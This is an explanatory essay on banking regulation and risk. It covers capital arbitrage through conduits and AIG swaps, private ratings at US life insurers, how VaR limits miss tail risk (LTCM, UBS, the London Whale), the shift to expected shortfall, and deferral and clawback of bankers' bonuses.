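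A bank might also guarantee a conduit for a better reason. It often knows more about the assets than outside investors do, and will choose them more carefully if it bears the losses. Acharya and colleagues accept this, but point out that it would normally justify keeping only part of the risk.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. By December, the amount of this paper outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. Conduits with weaker guarantees had the most trouble selling new paper, so investors were evidently judging the banks' guarantees as well as the assets.

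Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, all of it under weaker guarantees. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, but this range assumes that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. The repayments are firmer evidence that the banks bore nearly all the losses. Share prices also fell further at banks with more conduit paper. In the month after the run began, shares in a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its entire equity returned 2.3 percentage points less than shares in a bank without conduits.

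### AIG and the European banks

Banks could also keep loans on their books and reduce the capital they were required to hold by buying protection. The American insurer AIG sold this protection through credit default swaps, contracts whose seller collects a regular fee and pays if borrowers default. AIG's annual report for 2007 listed $527 billion of swaps on the safest layers of debt pools. Banks, mostly in Europe, had bought $379 billion of these to lower their capital requirements rather than their risk.

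Under Basel I, a European bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans. AIG used a French bank it owned to insure such loans through swaps. The rules then treated the insured loans as a claim on AIG's bank. Claims on banks in developed countries had a weight of only 20%, so the requirement fell to $1.6 million.

The buyers generally kept the first losses, so AIG would have to pay only in a severe recession. The banks were protected against further losses only if AIG could still pay during such a recession.

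The US government rescued AIG in September 2008. The capital-relief swaps caused hardly any losses. The cash demands that AIG could not meet came mainly from its swaps on mortgage CDOs and its securities-lending business. But if AIG had failed, the European banks would have lost their capital relief during the crisis, when new capital was hardest to raise.

### Why some banks held so many top-rated tranches

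Most American banks held very few highly rated tranches. Erel and colleagues estimate that the median bank had less than 0.2% of its assets in them. Banks with large trading portfolios had about 5% in 2006, and Citigroup had 10.7%, or roughly $201 billion, including its off-balance-sheet holdings.

These differences are a problem for the simplest version of the arbitrage theory. If a low capital requirement and a good yield were reason enough to buy, most banks should have bought. More plausibly, capital savings mattered more to some banks than to others. The banks with large holdings were those that created many securitizations themselves, and Erel and colleagues suggest that arbitrage may also have been most valuable to these banks.

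The link with securitization also has simpler explanations. A bank needs a stock of mortgage securities to assemble CDOs, and may have to hold the finished tranches until it finds buyers. In 2007, some banks were left with tranches they could not sell, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because holdings had already grown along with the securitization business in earlier years. A bank might also have kept top-rated tranches deliberately, to show buyers that it trusted its own products.

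A bank's staff may have trusted the tranches. Those who built them would have felt better able to judge them, and the yields made them look like a bargain. Erel and colleagues found no relation between a bank's holdings and an index of how independent and influential its risk managers were. This counts against the idea that only badly run banks bought the tranches, but not against the idea that staff trusted them, because a well-run risk department could have made the same mistake about house prices as everyone else.

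Capital arbitrage is hard to separate from mistaken belief, because holding a tranche to save capital makes little sense if the bank expects to lose more than it saves. The capital rules let banks hold large amounts of these tranches against little capital, but a bank that understood the tail risk would probably not have wanted $201 billion of them.

An evaluator using the usual measures would have missed the risk. Before the crisis, banks with larger holdings looked no riskier than similar banks when judged by leverage or estimated distance from default. During the crisis, shares in the fifth of banks with the largest holdings returned about 14% less than shares in other banks.

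### Private ratings at American life insurers

American life insurers' capital requirements still depend on credit ratings, although American banks' requirements no longer do. Insurers can now use private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and a limited group of investors. State regulators, who coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), treat these ratings the same as public ones when calculating required capital.

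*Rating Without Market Discipline* (Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, 2026) found that insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) report these figures in a critical reply for KBRA, which issues private ratings. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, gives nearly the same total, $478 billion.

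A change in the capital rules in 2021 gave researchers a way to test why insurers wanted these ratings. Before then, the NAIC sorted bonds into six categories, and every bond from AAA to A− carried a capital charge of 0.39% of its value. An insurer could therefore buy A− bonds instead of AAA bonds for their higher yield without needing more capital. The new schedule has twenty categories. It lowered the charge for AAA bonds to 0.16% and raised it to 1.02% for A− bonds.

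Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that insurers that lost from the new schedule moved further into privately rated bonds than those that gained, especially if they had little capital to spare. An insurer whose exposure to the change was one standard deviation higher increased its privately rated share by an extra 0.77 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.57% before the reform. A desire to keep information confidential would not by itself explain this difference. The losers did not make a similar move into bonds that were privately placed (sold directly to a few investors) but had public ratings, which suggests that they wanted the private ratings and not simply assets that rarely trade.

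The two papers disagree about the timing. Gschossmann and colleagues found no difference between losers and gainers before the reform, and a gap that kept widening afterwards. Drexler and Polacek found that large insurers with more to lose were already using more private ratings in 2018, and that the effect peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. They attribute the early start to insurers anticipating the reform, because the NAIC had published the proposed charges in 2017. But insurers that were used to buying the riskiest bonds in each category might have moved into private credit anyway.

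The reform also explains only a small part of the growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, equal to about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held.

### Are the private ratings too high?

Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. The capital charge on a privately rated bond was about 1.9 percentage points lower than on a comparable publicly rated bond. The reform appeared to make the most affected insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared after a correction for inflated ratings.

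Investors also demanded higher yields on privately rated bonds. Drexler and Polacek estimate that these bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than other bonds with the same rating, similar to the gap between bonds rated three notches apart (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB−). Part of the extra yield compensates investors for the difficulty of selling the bonds, which credit ratings are not supposed to measure. Drexler and Polacek estimate that part at 0.47 points if insurers sold their entire holding of an issue.

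Defaults are a more direct test. Each year, 0.43% of investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted, against 0.09% of those with public ratings. After adjusting for the bonds' features, Drexler and Polacek found a gap of 1.3 percentage points over their sample period for bonds rated BBB+ or better, and none for riskier bonds. The gap nearly vanished when they compared bonds with similar yields. Investors therefore seem to have understood the risk, but the insurers' capital requirements did not reflect it.

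Li and colleagues instead used impairments, which are write-downs an insurer records when it no longer expects to recover a bond's full cost. The Royal Gazette reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, although loss rates stayed below 1%. But according to Cox and colleagues, the strongest evidence came from bonds below investment grade, where Drexler and Polacek found no difference in defaults.

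Their different measures may explain some of this. Drexler and Polacek counted a bond as defaulted when it entered the NAIC's lowest category, and a bond's category usually depends on its rating. Li and colleagues found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often, so this method could miss some troubled ones. The privately rated bonds also had only 64 defaults, too few to settle which grades are most inflated.

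### The insurers' and regulators' replies

Li and colleagues estimated the cost by lowering every private rating by two notches, which raised the industry's required capital by about $4 billion. Institutional Investor puts the figure at up to $4.5 billion. Cox and colleagues object that nobody observed a two-notch error across the whole market, and that the method treats a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars. They add that even if the estimate were right, it would equal only about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

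This is a reasonable objection to calling the whole industry undercapitalized, but the holdings are unevenly distributed. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that privately rated bonds make up 36% of the portfolio at Everlake and 24% at Athene, both owned by private-equity firms. The losses also come from fairly calm years, so they are weak evidence of how many of these bonds would fail together in a recession. Life insurers are less exposed to a run than the conduits were, though, because they raise most of their money through long-term policies instead of 30-day debt.

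Insurers say that private ratings protect confidential information. According to Private Equity Wire, they also argue that their private credit strategies have performed well across market cycles for decades.

Regulators have gradually asked for more evidence. Since 2022 insurers have had to give the NAIC the report behind each private rating, and since 2024 a bond without one receives a capital charge of 23.8%. In 2024 the NAIC's analysts warned that private ratings seemed much higher than the grades its valuation office would give, as ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported. Gschossmann and colleagues note that the NAIC withdrew a report in May 2025 on inflated private ratings, after a dispute among rating agencies.

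In August 2024 the NAIC also gave its valuation office the power to challenge individual ratings, starting in January 2026. KBRA (2026) reported in June that the NAIC had delayed the start.

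## What happens when traders are limited by a measure that ignores the worst losses?

The capital rules for loans and mortgage tranches used fixed weights, but since the end of 1997, international rules have let large banks use their own models to calculate capital for the securities and derivatives they trade every day. These models use a measure called value-at-risk, or VaR, which banks also use to limit how much risk their traders take. A trader who wants more risk than the limit allows has a reason to take it in a form that VaR doesn't measure.

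### Two traders with the same VaR

VaR is the loss that a position should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. If *L* is the loss over one day, the 99% VaR is the value *v* for which

P(L ≤ v) = 0.99.

A bank should expect to lose more than *v* on one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days:

ES = E[L | L > v].

Suppose trader A's daily results follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Trader B takes similar positions and also sells protection against a rare event. B collects $250,000 every day and pays out $50 million on one day in 200, on average. The protection is fairly priced, so both traders break even in the long run.

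| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $2.33 million | $2.32 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $2.67 million | $26.2 million |

The payout has a probability of 0.5%, so it falls within the worst 1% of days. Selling the protection lowers B's VaR slightly, because the premium offsets some ordinary losses. If the payout were $500 million instead of $50 million and the premium stayed the same, B's VaR would still be $2.32 million.

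Banks and regulators usually check a VaR model by counting the days when losses exceed the VaR. This would not expose B, because both traders should have two or three such days a year. B also has a 90% chance of no payout in any given month.

### The best strategy under a VaR limit

B might be trying to get around the limit, but an investor with no such intention can end up in a similar position. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out the best strategy for an investor who dislikes risk and has to keep the probability of a large loss below a set level. If *W* is the investor's wealth at the end of the period, the limit is

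P(W ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted probability of ending below the floor, such as 1%.

The investor can trade continuously and without costs, and can buy a payoff tied to any state of the economy. A dollar that arrives in a crash costs more in advance than a dollar that arrives in a boom. The cheapest way to comply with the limit is therefore to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst states, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Paying for the insurance leaves the investor with less money in every state that it doesn't cover, including the worst ones.

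One of the paper's examples has an investor with $100, a horizon of one year, a floor of $90 and a permitted probability of 1%. The safe rate is 5% and shares have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The paper's formulas give the following results:

| | Without a limit | With the VaR limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending below $90 | 28% | 1% |
| Chance of ending with exactly $90 | none | 37% |
| Most the investor can have left in the worst 1% of cases | $45 | $40 |

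With the limit, the investor never ends the year with between $40 and $90. The losses are so large because this investor tolerates a lot of risk and, without the limit, would borrow to hold $160 of shares for every $100 of wealth.

The limit can also encourage gambling after a bad start. If the investor's $100 has dropped to about $49 by the middle of the year, the best strategy is to put a share of the remaining money into stocks that is about 1.7 times what an investor without the limit would choose. This offers some chance of getting back to $90, and the limit ignores how far below $90 the investor ends up. In this example, the chance of such a bad start is less than one in a thousand.

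Basak and Shapiro then replaced the VaR limit with a limit on the expected loss below the floor, measured by the cost of insuring against it. This measure is close to expected shortfall, but it counts losses below a fixed level of wealth rather than losses in a fixed share of cases. The investor now buys some insurance for the worst states too, and has more money in them than with no limit. The investor also never puts a larger share of wealth in stocks than they would without a limit.

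In many of their examples, investors with a VaR limit lost two to ten times as much in the worst states as those with an expected-loss limit. But the ratio depends on how strict the expected-loss limit is. For the investor above, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2 over a three-month horizon when the two limits allowed roughly the same total loss. The VaR limit increased losses in the worst states by only 1% to 10% compared with having no limit. So the model shows that a VaR limit doesn't protect against disasters, but not that it is a major cause of them.

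The results also depend on prices moving without sudden jumps. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added jumps, the investor moved towards insuring against all losses below the floor, which reduces the problem.

Economists who use this kind of model disagree about how VaR limits affect markets. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with these limits make share prices more volatile when markets are falling and less volatile when they are rising. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices and the volatility smile*, found that such investors tend to reduce volatility overall, although the limits can sometimes have undesirable effects.

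### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund run by John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, with the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes among his partners. According to Lleo and Ziemba, it returned 19.9% after fees in its partial first year, 1994, and then 42.8%, 40.8% and 17.1% in the next three years, turning each dollar into $2.82.

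The fund bought bonds that seemed cheap and sold similar ones that seemed expensive, expecting the prices to converge. The price differences were tiny, so it needed large positions to make a good profit. Lleo and Ziemba report that in 1998 it had about $129 billion of assets and had borrowed about $125 billion. If its assets had fallen by 3% or 4% without a matching gain on the bonds it had sold, its capital would have been wiped out. *Case Study*, a teaching note on the collapse, explains that the partners considered the net risk small because the two sides of each trade moved closely together in their models.

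The measured risk of such a trade is very sensitive to the correlation between the two bonds. If both are equally volatile and have a correlation of ρ, the volatility of the combined position, as a multiple of one bond's volatility, is

√(2(1 − ρ)).

With a correlation of 0.98, this is 0.2. If the correlation drops to 0.80, it rises to 0.63, so the position is more than three times as risky as the fund's model indicated.

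Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concluded that the fund had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its positions. It also used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Any fund that looks for the highest return at a given measured risk tends to pick trades whose risk happened to look unusually low in its data. The measured risk of those trades then understates their true risk, for the same reason that the best of 30 unskilled managers appears skilled. Jorion describes the resulting positions as bets on extreme events.

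The rush to safe assets after Russia's default in August 1998 hit the fund hard. The gap between the yields on emerging-market debt and US Treasury bonds rose from 3.3 percentage points in October 1997 to 6 in July 1998 and 17 in September. Other firms had copied LTCM's trades, so many were trying to sell the same bonds, and there were few buyers. LTCM lost about 95% of its capital, or $4.6 billion. A group of major banks, coordinated by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then put in new money, as MacKenzie recounts in *Arbitrage*.

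Lleo and Ziemba blame the size of the bets more than the risk model. At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion of the fund's $6.7 billion to investors, because they wanted a higher return on less capital. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since an underestimate of the risk would have made the remaining capital look sufficient. The market movements of 2007 and 2008 were much larger than those of 1998, and would have destroyed the fund if it had survived until then.

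### UBS's hedged mortgage securities

In April 2008 the Swiss bank UBS published a report to its shareholders on how it had lost $18.7 billion on the American mortgage market in 2007. About half of the loss came from "super senior" tranches of mortgage CDOs, which ranked above the ordinary AAA tranches. One trading desk had built up about $50 billion of them by September 2007.

For many of these tranches, UBS bought protection against only the first few percent of losses, typically 2% to 4%. Its analysis of past prices indicated that losses would not exceed that. The bank's risk systems treated the positions as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its VaR. If such a tranche had a face value of $1 billion and 3% protection, and its price fell by 30%, UBS would lose $270 million on a position with a reported VaR of zero.

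The unhedged tranches also added little to VaR, because the model estimated their risk from five years of AAA securities prices, which had barely moved. Still, more than half of the losses on super senior tranches came from the partly hedged ones.

The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model would have bought the same kind of hedge, which covers moderate losses and leaves the bank exposed to extreme ones. UBS's report doesn't show that the desk deliberately exploited the VaR limit, and the staff apparently believed the protection was sufficient. But they could remove a position from the risk figures by insuring a few percent of it, so they had little reason to question that belief, especially when their bonuses depended on the profits.

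### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives from London, where one trader's positions were so large that other traders called him the London Whale. The Senate subcommittee that had studied the rating agencies published its investigation of these trades in 2013. The face value of the credit positions, after offsetting contracts against each other, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

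In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, and by January 27 its VaR had reached $132 million. The bank then introduced a new model, which calculated a VaR of $66 million. The office was now well within its limit, though it had not reduced its positions, and it went on to increase them.

The new model relied on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This probably made prices look about half as volatile as they were. The bank returned to the old model in May and eventually lost $6.2 billion on the trades.

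Even an accurate VaR would have given little idea of a loss that size. The bank's VaR covered a single day of trading, but the office's positions were too large to sell even in a few weeks without moving prices against the bank. Another of the bank's measures estimated how much the positions could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In late February that estimate reached $6.3 billion, almost exactly what the bank later lost, but the office's chief market risk officer dismissed it as "garbage".

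### The case for VaR

Defenders of VaR can fairly point out that JPMorgan had a better warning and ignored it. They also argue that critics expect too much of the measure. A bank with a 99% VaR should expect losses above it several times a year, so one such loss does not by itself show that the model has failed. Lo has objections to VaR, but he credits it with making institutional investors think about risk in a more disciplined way.

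VaR can also be reasonably accurate at what it is meant to measure. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), Jorion tested several models on American shares, Treasury bonds and the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark from 1980 to 2001. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.5% to 1.9% of days if the model assumed a bell curve, and on 0.8% to 1.2% if it used the actual distribution of the previous year's returns.

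Jorion was mainly replying to the charge that VaR had made the crisis of 1998 worse. According to this theory, a rise in volatility increases every bank's VaR, the banks sell risky assets to get back within their limits, and the sales raise volatility further. He argued that the capital rules reacted too slowly to cause this. They set a bank's capital requirement for market risk at

max(yesterday's VaR, k × average VaR over the last 60 days),

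where *k* is at least 3. The VaR would have to more than triple in a day before yesterday's figure mattered. For a fixed holding of American shares, the requirement rose gradually in 1998 and peaked only at the end of November, after the crisis had ended. Many banks also held more capital than the rules required.

He added that banks did not all have the same positions, citing an average correlation of only 0.12 between the daily trading results of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. This is weaker evidence, since Lo's model shows that results can have a low average correlation and still fall together in a crisis. The argument about slow capital requirements also doesn't rule out forced selling by traders whose own limits reacted faster, or by hedge funds, which were not subject to the bank rules.

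Jorion accepts that traders could exploit a VaR limit by taking a small chance of a very large loss, though he thinks this is more likely on individual trading desks than across a whole bank. He recommends also measuring losses beyond VaR and running stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a specified crisis.

In *Against Value-at-Risk*, a reply to Jorion, Nassim Taleb objects to the "misplaced concreteness" of a single number based on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. He would rather have a risk manager state how much the bank would lose if certain securities reached certain prices. Lo similarly suggests looking at VaR under different market conditions. For example, a portfolio with a weekly VaR of $10 million might have a VaR of $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more, and $1 million otherwise. The two separate figures would give a bank a much better idea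 of what it might lose in a crash.

By 2009, Jorion himself was calling for more stress testing. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, he maintained that even perfect risk management cannot rule out large losses, but acknowledged that 2007 and 2008 had exposed serious flaws in the models. But using several measures doesn't help if they share the same mistake. UBS also ran stress tests, and these too treated its partly protected tranches as fully hedged.

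### The move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, first responded in 2009 by requiring banks to calculate a second VaR from a period of severe market stress, so that a few calm years could no longer make their positions look safe. In 2016 the committee decided to replace VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall in the capital calculation. It published a revised version of the rules in 2019.

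Switching from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall makes almost no difference for a position whose returns follow a bell curve, because the two measures equal 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Both come to about $2.3 million for trader A, but for trader B the switch raises the figure from $2.3 million to $11.7 million.

Expected shortfall also removes a flaw that Artzner and colleagues described in 1999. The VaR of a whole bank can be larger than the combined VaR of its parts. Suppose two desks each sell protection with a 0.6% daily chance of a payout. Neither desk's payout affects its own 99% VaR. But if the payouts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1.2%, so the VaR of the two desks together includes a payout. A bank could therefore keep the risk from counting against its desks' VaR limits by splitting it between them. The expected shortfall of the whole bank is never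 larger than the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls.

The new rules also address some of the other problems in the three cases. Banks must assume that hard-to-sell positions will take longer to exit, up to 120 days in some cases. They can no longer use their own models for securitizations, such as the tranches that UBS held.

Expected shortfall is harder to check against results than VaR. A supervisor can test a VaR model by counting how often losses exceed it, but testing expected shortfall also requires the size of those losses, and only about six trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. Trader B has a 29% chance of going a year without a payout. In such a year, the average loss on the worst days would be a little over $2 million, and a correct estimate of $11.7 million would look far too high. The Basel rules therefore still require banks' models to be tested by counting losses above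 VaR.

Banks also have to estimate expected shortfall from past prices. If trader B's protection has never paid out in the data, and nobody adds a payout to the model, both measures will miss the risk. Using data from a past period of stress helps only if the next crisis affects the same positions. Since Lo's observer could need 475 years to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, a bank is unlikely to know the average size of such disasters any better.

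The new rules already apply in Canada and Japan, but in October 2026 large banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom still based their market-risk capital on VaR. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and decided to rewrite it after banks objected to the higher capital requirements. The European Union has postponed its rules twice, partly to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage against American ones, and in 2025 it set the start date as January 1, 2027. The British rules are due to start the same day, but the part covering banks' own models, including expected shortfall, will not apply until 2028.

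## Did pay reward risk before it showed, and did deferral and clawback change that?

Traders have more reason to get around a risk limit if the bank pays their bonuses before any losses occur. Suppose a trader runs a $100 million position that gains $10 million a year for six years and loses the whole $100 million in the seventh. The bank takes out the gains each year and pays the trader 20% of them as a bonus. Over the seven years, the position loses a net $40 million, and the trader earns $12 million in bonuses.

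Taleb and Sandis model this kind of pay as a fixed share of each period's profit. The payments stop after bad enough results, but the trader never has to return any. The trader's income therefore depends on how many good years come before the crash, but not on how much the crash costs the bank.

Now suppose the bank defers each bonus for four years and, when the position collapses, cancels whatever it still owes. By then the trader has received only the bonuses for the first two years. In practice, banks often pay part of a bonus immediately and the rest in yearly installments, so the trader keeps more.

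| How the bank pays each bonus | Trader's total before the crash |
|---|---|
| All in cash at the end of the year | $12 million |
| All of it four years later | $4 million |
| A quarter after each of the next four years | $7 million |
| 40% in cash, the rest in quarters over four years | $9 million |

Clawback, or taking back a bonus already paid, could in principle recover these sums too, but only if the contract covered bonuses paid that long ago and the trader still had the money.

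Deferral is less of a deterrent when nobody knows when the crash will come. If the position has a 1-in-100 chance of collapsing each month, a trader has a 62% chance of collecting a bonus deferred for four years. The delay makes the position less attractive, but it is still better for the trader than an honest position that earns no bonus.

### Can a contract screen out managers without skill?

Foster and Young's theorem about unskilled managers who imitate skilled ones also shows how much the imitators can earn. Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of any gains above a benchmark. In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a manager called Oz who raises $100 million and sells options on an event that the market prices at a one-in-ten chance. If the event doesn't happen, Oz nets over $3 million in his first year.

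In a longer example, a skilled manager starts with $100 million and beats a safe rate of 5% by 10% every year for ten years. Foster and Young calculate that this manager earns over $80 million in fees. An imitator who matches these returns until his fund crashes can expect to earn a little over $40 million in fees, although his clients do no better on average than they would in government bonds.

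Holding back the 20% bonus until the end of the tenth year, one proposed remedy, barely reduces the imitator's expected earnings. Including the yearly 2% fee, they are about $41 million before interest, compared with about $42 million if he received a bonus every year. The working paper gives the expected value of the deferred bonus as $43.3 million, but that is the payment if the fund survives all ten years. The chance of that is 38.6%, so the expected value is about $16.7 million. A crash could prevent him from collecting the deferred bonus, but ten years of compounding make it much larger.

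Many funds also use a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. An imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it crashes, so this rule does not reduce his bonuses. Requiring managers to invest their own money does not help either, because the imitator's stake earns as much on average as it would in government bonds, and he may be able to hedge it privately.

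Foster and Young find penalties more promising in theory, but they also fail. Suppose the manager has to deposit $10 million, which he forfeits if the fund crashes. Ignoring interest at the safe rate, the skilled manager could have turned that $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it himself, so he will open the fund only if the fees exceed $15.9 million. The imitator has a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit and a 38.6% chance of collecting the fees. He breaks even when

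0.386 × fees = 0.614 × $10 million,

which also gives fees of $15.9 million. Any penalty large enough to keep out the imitator therefore keeps out the skilled manager as well. The published article, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, concludes that this problem affects every pay contract based only on returns.

The argument assumes that imitators care only about their average earnings. A manager who fears ruin would be easier to deter, but Foster and Young reply that he could spread the risk by running several funds with independent strategies.

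A bank can also inspect its traders' positions, unlike a hedge fund's clients, and deferral gives it time to discover the risks in them before it pays the traders. But inspection helps only if someone understands the risk. UBS could see its mortgage tranches and still treated them as hedged.

### What the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, its chief executive, Richard Fuld, held about 10.8 million shares. They had been worth $931 million at their peak in early 2007. Some commentators argued that executives who lost so much must have misjudged the risk, and that their pay could not have encouraged them to take it.

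In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns had earned from bonuses and share sales before the collapse. Bear Stearns was another investment bank, which JPMorgan bought in an emergency sale in March 2008. The figures cover 2000 to 2008, in 2009 dollars.

| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
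| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of remaining shares | $29 million | none |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Neither bank took back any bonuses, and shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Lehman's board awarded its top executives cash bonuses for 2007, citing record results and the firm's "strong risk controls".

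Fuld gained about $222 million, but James Cayne, the chief executive of Bear Stearns for most of the period, gained only about $28 million on initial holdings worth $360 million. He would have made more by selling all his shares in 2000 and buying government bonds. The totals also include pay for more than eight years of work. They show that the executives' wealth was not wiped out, but they do not show that each of them profited from the risk.

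Both banks already made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay. The wait did little to stop long-serving executives from cashing out, because each year they could sell shares granted five years earlier. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise early if the share price rose enough, which it usually did within a year. Between 2000 and 2007, four of Lehman's top five sold 23.5 million shares, more than the 18.8 million they held in 2008.

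Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had an incentive to raise short-term results at the risk of a later disaster, but do not claim to have shown that the incentive affected any decision. The executives kept millions of shares they could have sold, so they evidently did not expect their banks to collapse when they did.

### Did banks with better incentives do better?

If poor incentives caused the losses, banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 American banks. They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 by how much he would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%.

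The banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis, and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid more in cash bonuses or options did not perform worse after controlling for other differences.

Few chief executives sold their shares before prices fell. On average, they lost $31.5 million on their shares by the end of 2008, about half of what the shares had been worth two years earlier. The median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of the shares they had held at the end of 2006. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders, and that the risks turned out badly.

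This is good evidence that chief executives did not knowingly drive their banks towards a crash, but weaker evidence that pay did not matter. A comparison between banks cannot detect the effect of incentives they all shared, such as yearly bonuses based on yearly profits. The count of executives' losses also starts at the end of 2006, when share prices were near their peak, so it leaves out what they had earned from the boom. This is why Fuld can appear to have lost heavily in one calculation and come out ahead in the other.

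A large stake in a bank can also encourage an executive to take risks. If a bank with $4 of its owners' money and $96 of debt takes a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing $10, its shareholders either gain $10 or lose their $4. On average they gain $3 at the lenders' expense, so an executive who acts faithfully for the shareholders should take the gamble. Paying executives in shares therefore does little to protect depositors, or the taxpayers who may have to rescue them.

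### Pay below the top

Top executives rarely choose individual trades, and the people who do may have much weaker reasons to avoid a disaster. Suppose the trader from the first example owns $5 million of shares in a bank worth $50 billion. The $100 million loss reduces the bank's value by 0.2%, which costs the trader $10,000, far less than the $2 million bonus from a single year.

A loan officer who earns a commission on each mortgage has even less reason to care whether the borrower repays it, especially if the lender sells the loan within weeks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve named traders and mortgage officers among the employees whose pay could encourage them to take dangerous risks.

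Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no relation between a bank's results and the incentives of its next four highest-paid executives. But banks did not have to publish the pay of individual traders or loan officers, so the study could not test whether their incentives were related to results. The case for regulating their pay rests more on the mechanism, and on examples such as the UBS desk, than on any comparison across banks.

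### The rules after 2008

In September 2009, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, set standards for pay at large financial firms. Under these standards, firms should defer, for at least three years, 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior executives and other employees whose decisions could seriously harm the firm. At least half of a bonus should be in shares or similar instruments, and firms should be able to cancel deferred pay if results turn out badly.

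The European Union wrote similar requirements into law in 2010 and later lengthened the usual minimum deferral to four or five years. It also capped bonuses at one year's fixed pay, or two with shareholders' approval. Banks responded partly by raising salaries, which they cannot cancel or claw back after a loss. Britain gave this as one reason for abolishing its version of the cap in 2023.

For years Britain had the strictest deferral rules of any major financial center. From 2016, senior managers at its largest banks had to wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses. Banks must be able to claw back bonuses awarded since 2015 for at least seven years. They must try to recover the money after misconduct, serious error or a serious failure of risk management. A large loss alone is not enough, so a trader whose position had passed every check might keep the bonus.

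The United States relies on a much narrower clawback rule. Since late 2023, a company listed on an American exchange that corrects a material error in its accounts has had to recover excess bonuses from its executives. The rule covers the three years before the correction and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong. The bank in the example would recover nothing under this rule, because the trader's gains were real and the accounts would need no correction. The rule also does not cover ordinary traders.

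In the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act, Congress told six agencies to ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial firms. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016. Under the 2016 version, top executives at the largest firms would have had to wait four years for at least 60% of their yearly bonuses, and firms could have clawed back bonuses for seven years after paying them. Some of the agencies revived that version in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. The rule was still unfinished in October 2026.

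### Britain shortens the wait

British regulators relaxed their rules in October 2025. The minimum deferral is now four years for everyone whose pay the rules cover. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, it had been up to seven years for the highest-paid senior managers, who then could not sell the shares for another six to twelve months. The regulators had first proposed five years for senior bankers.

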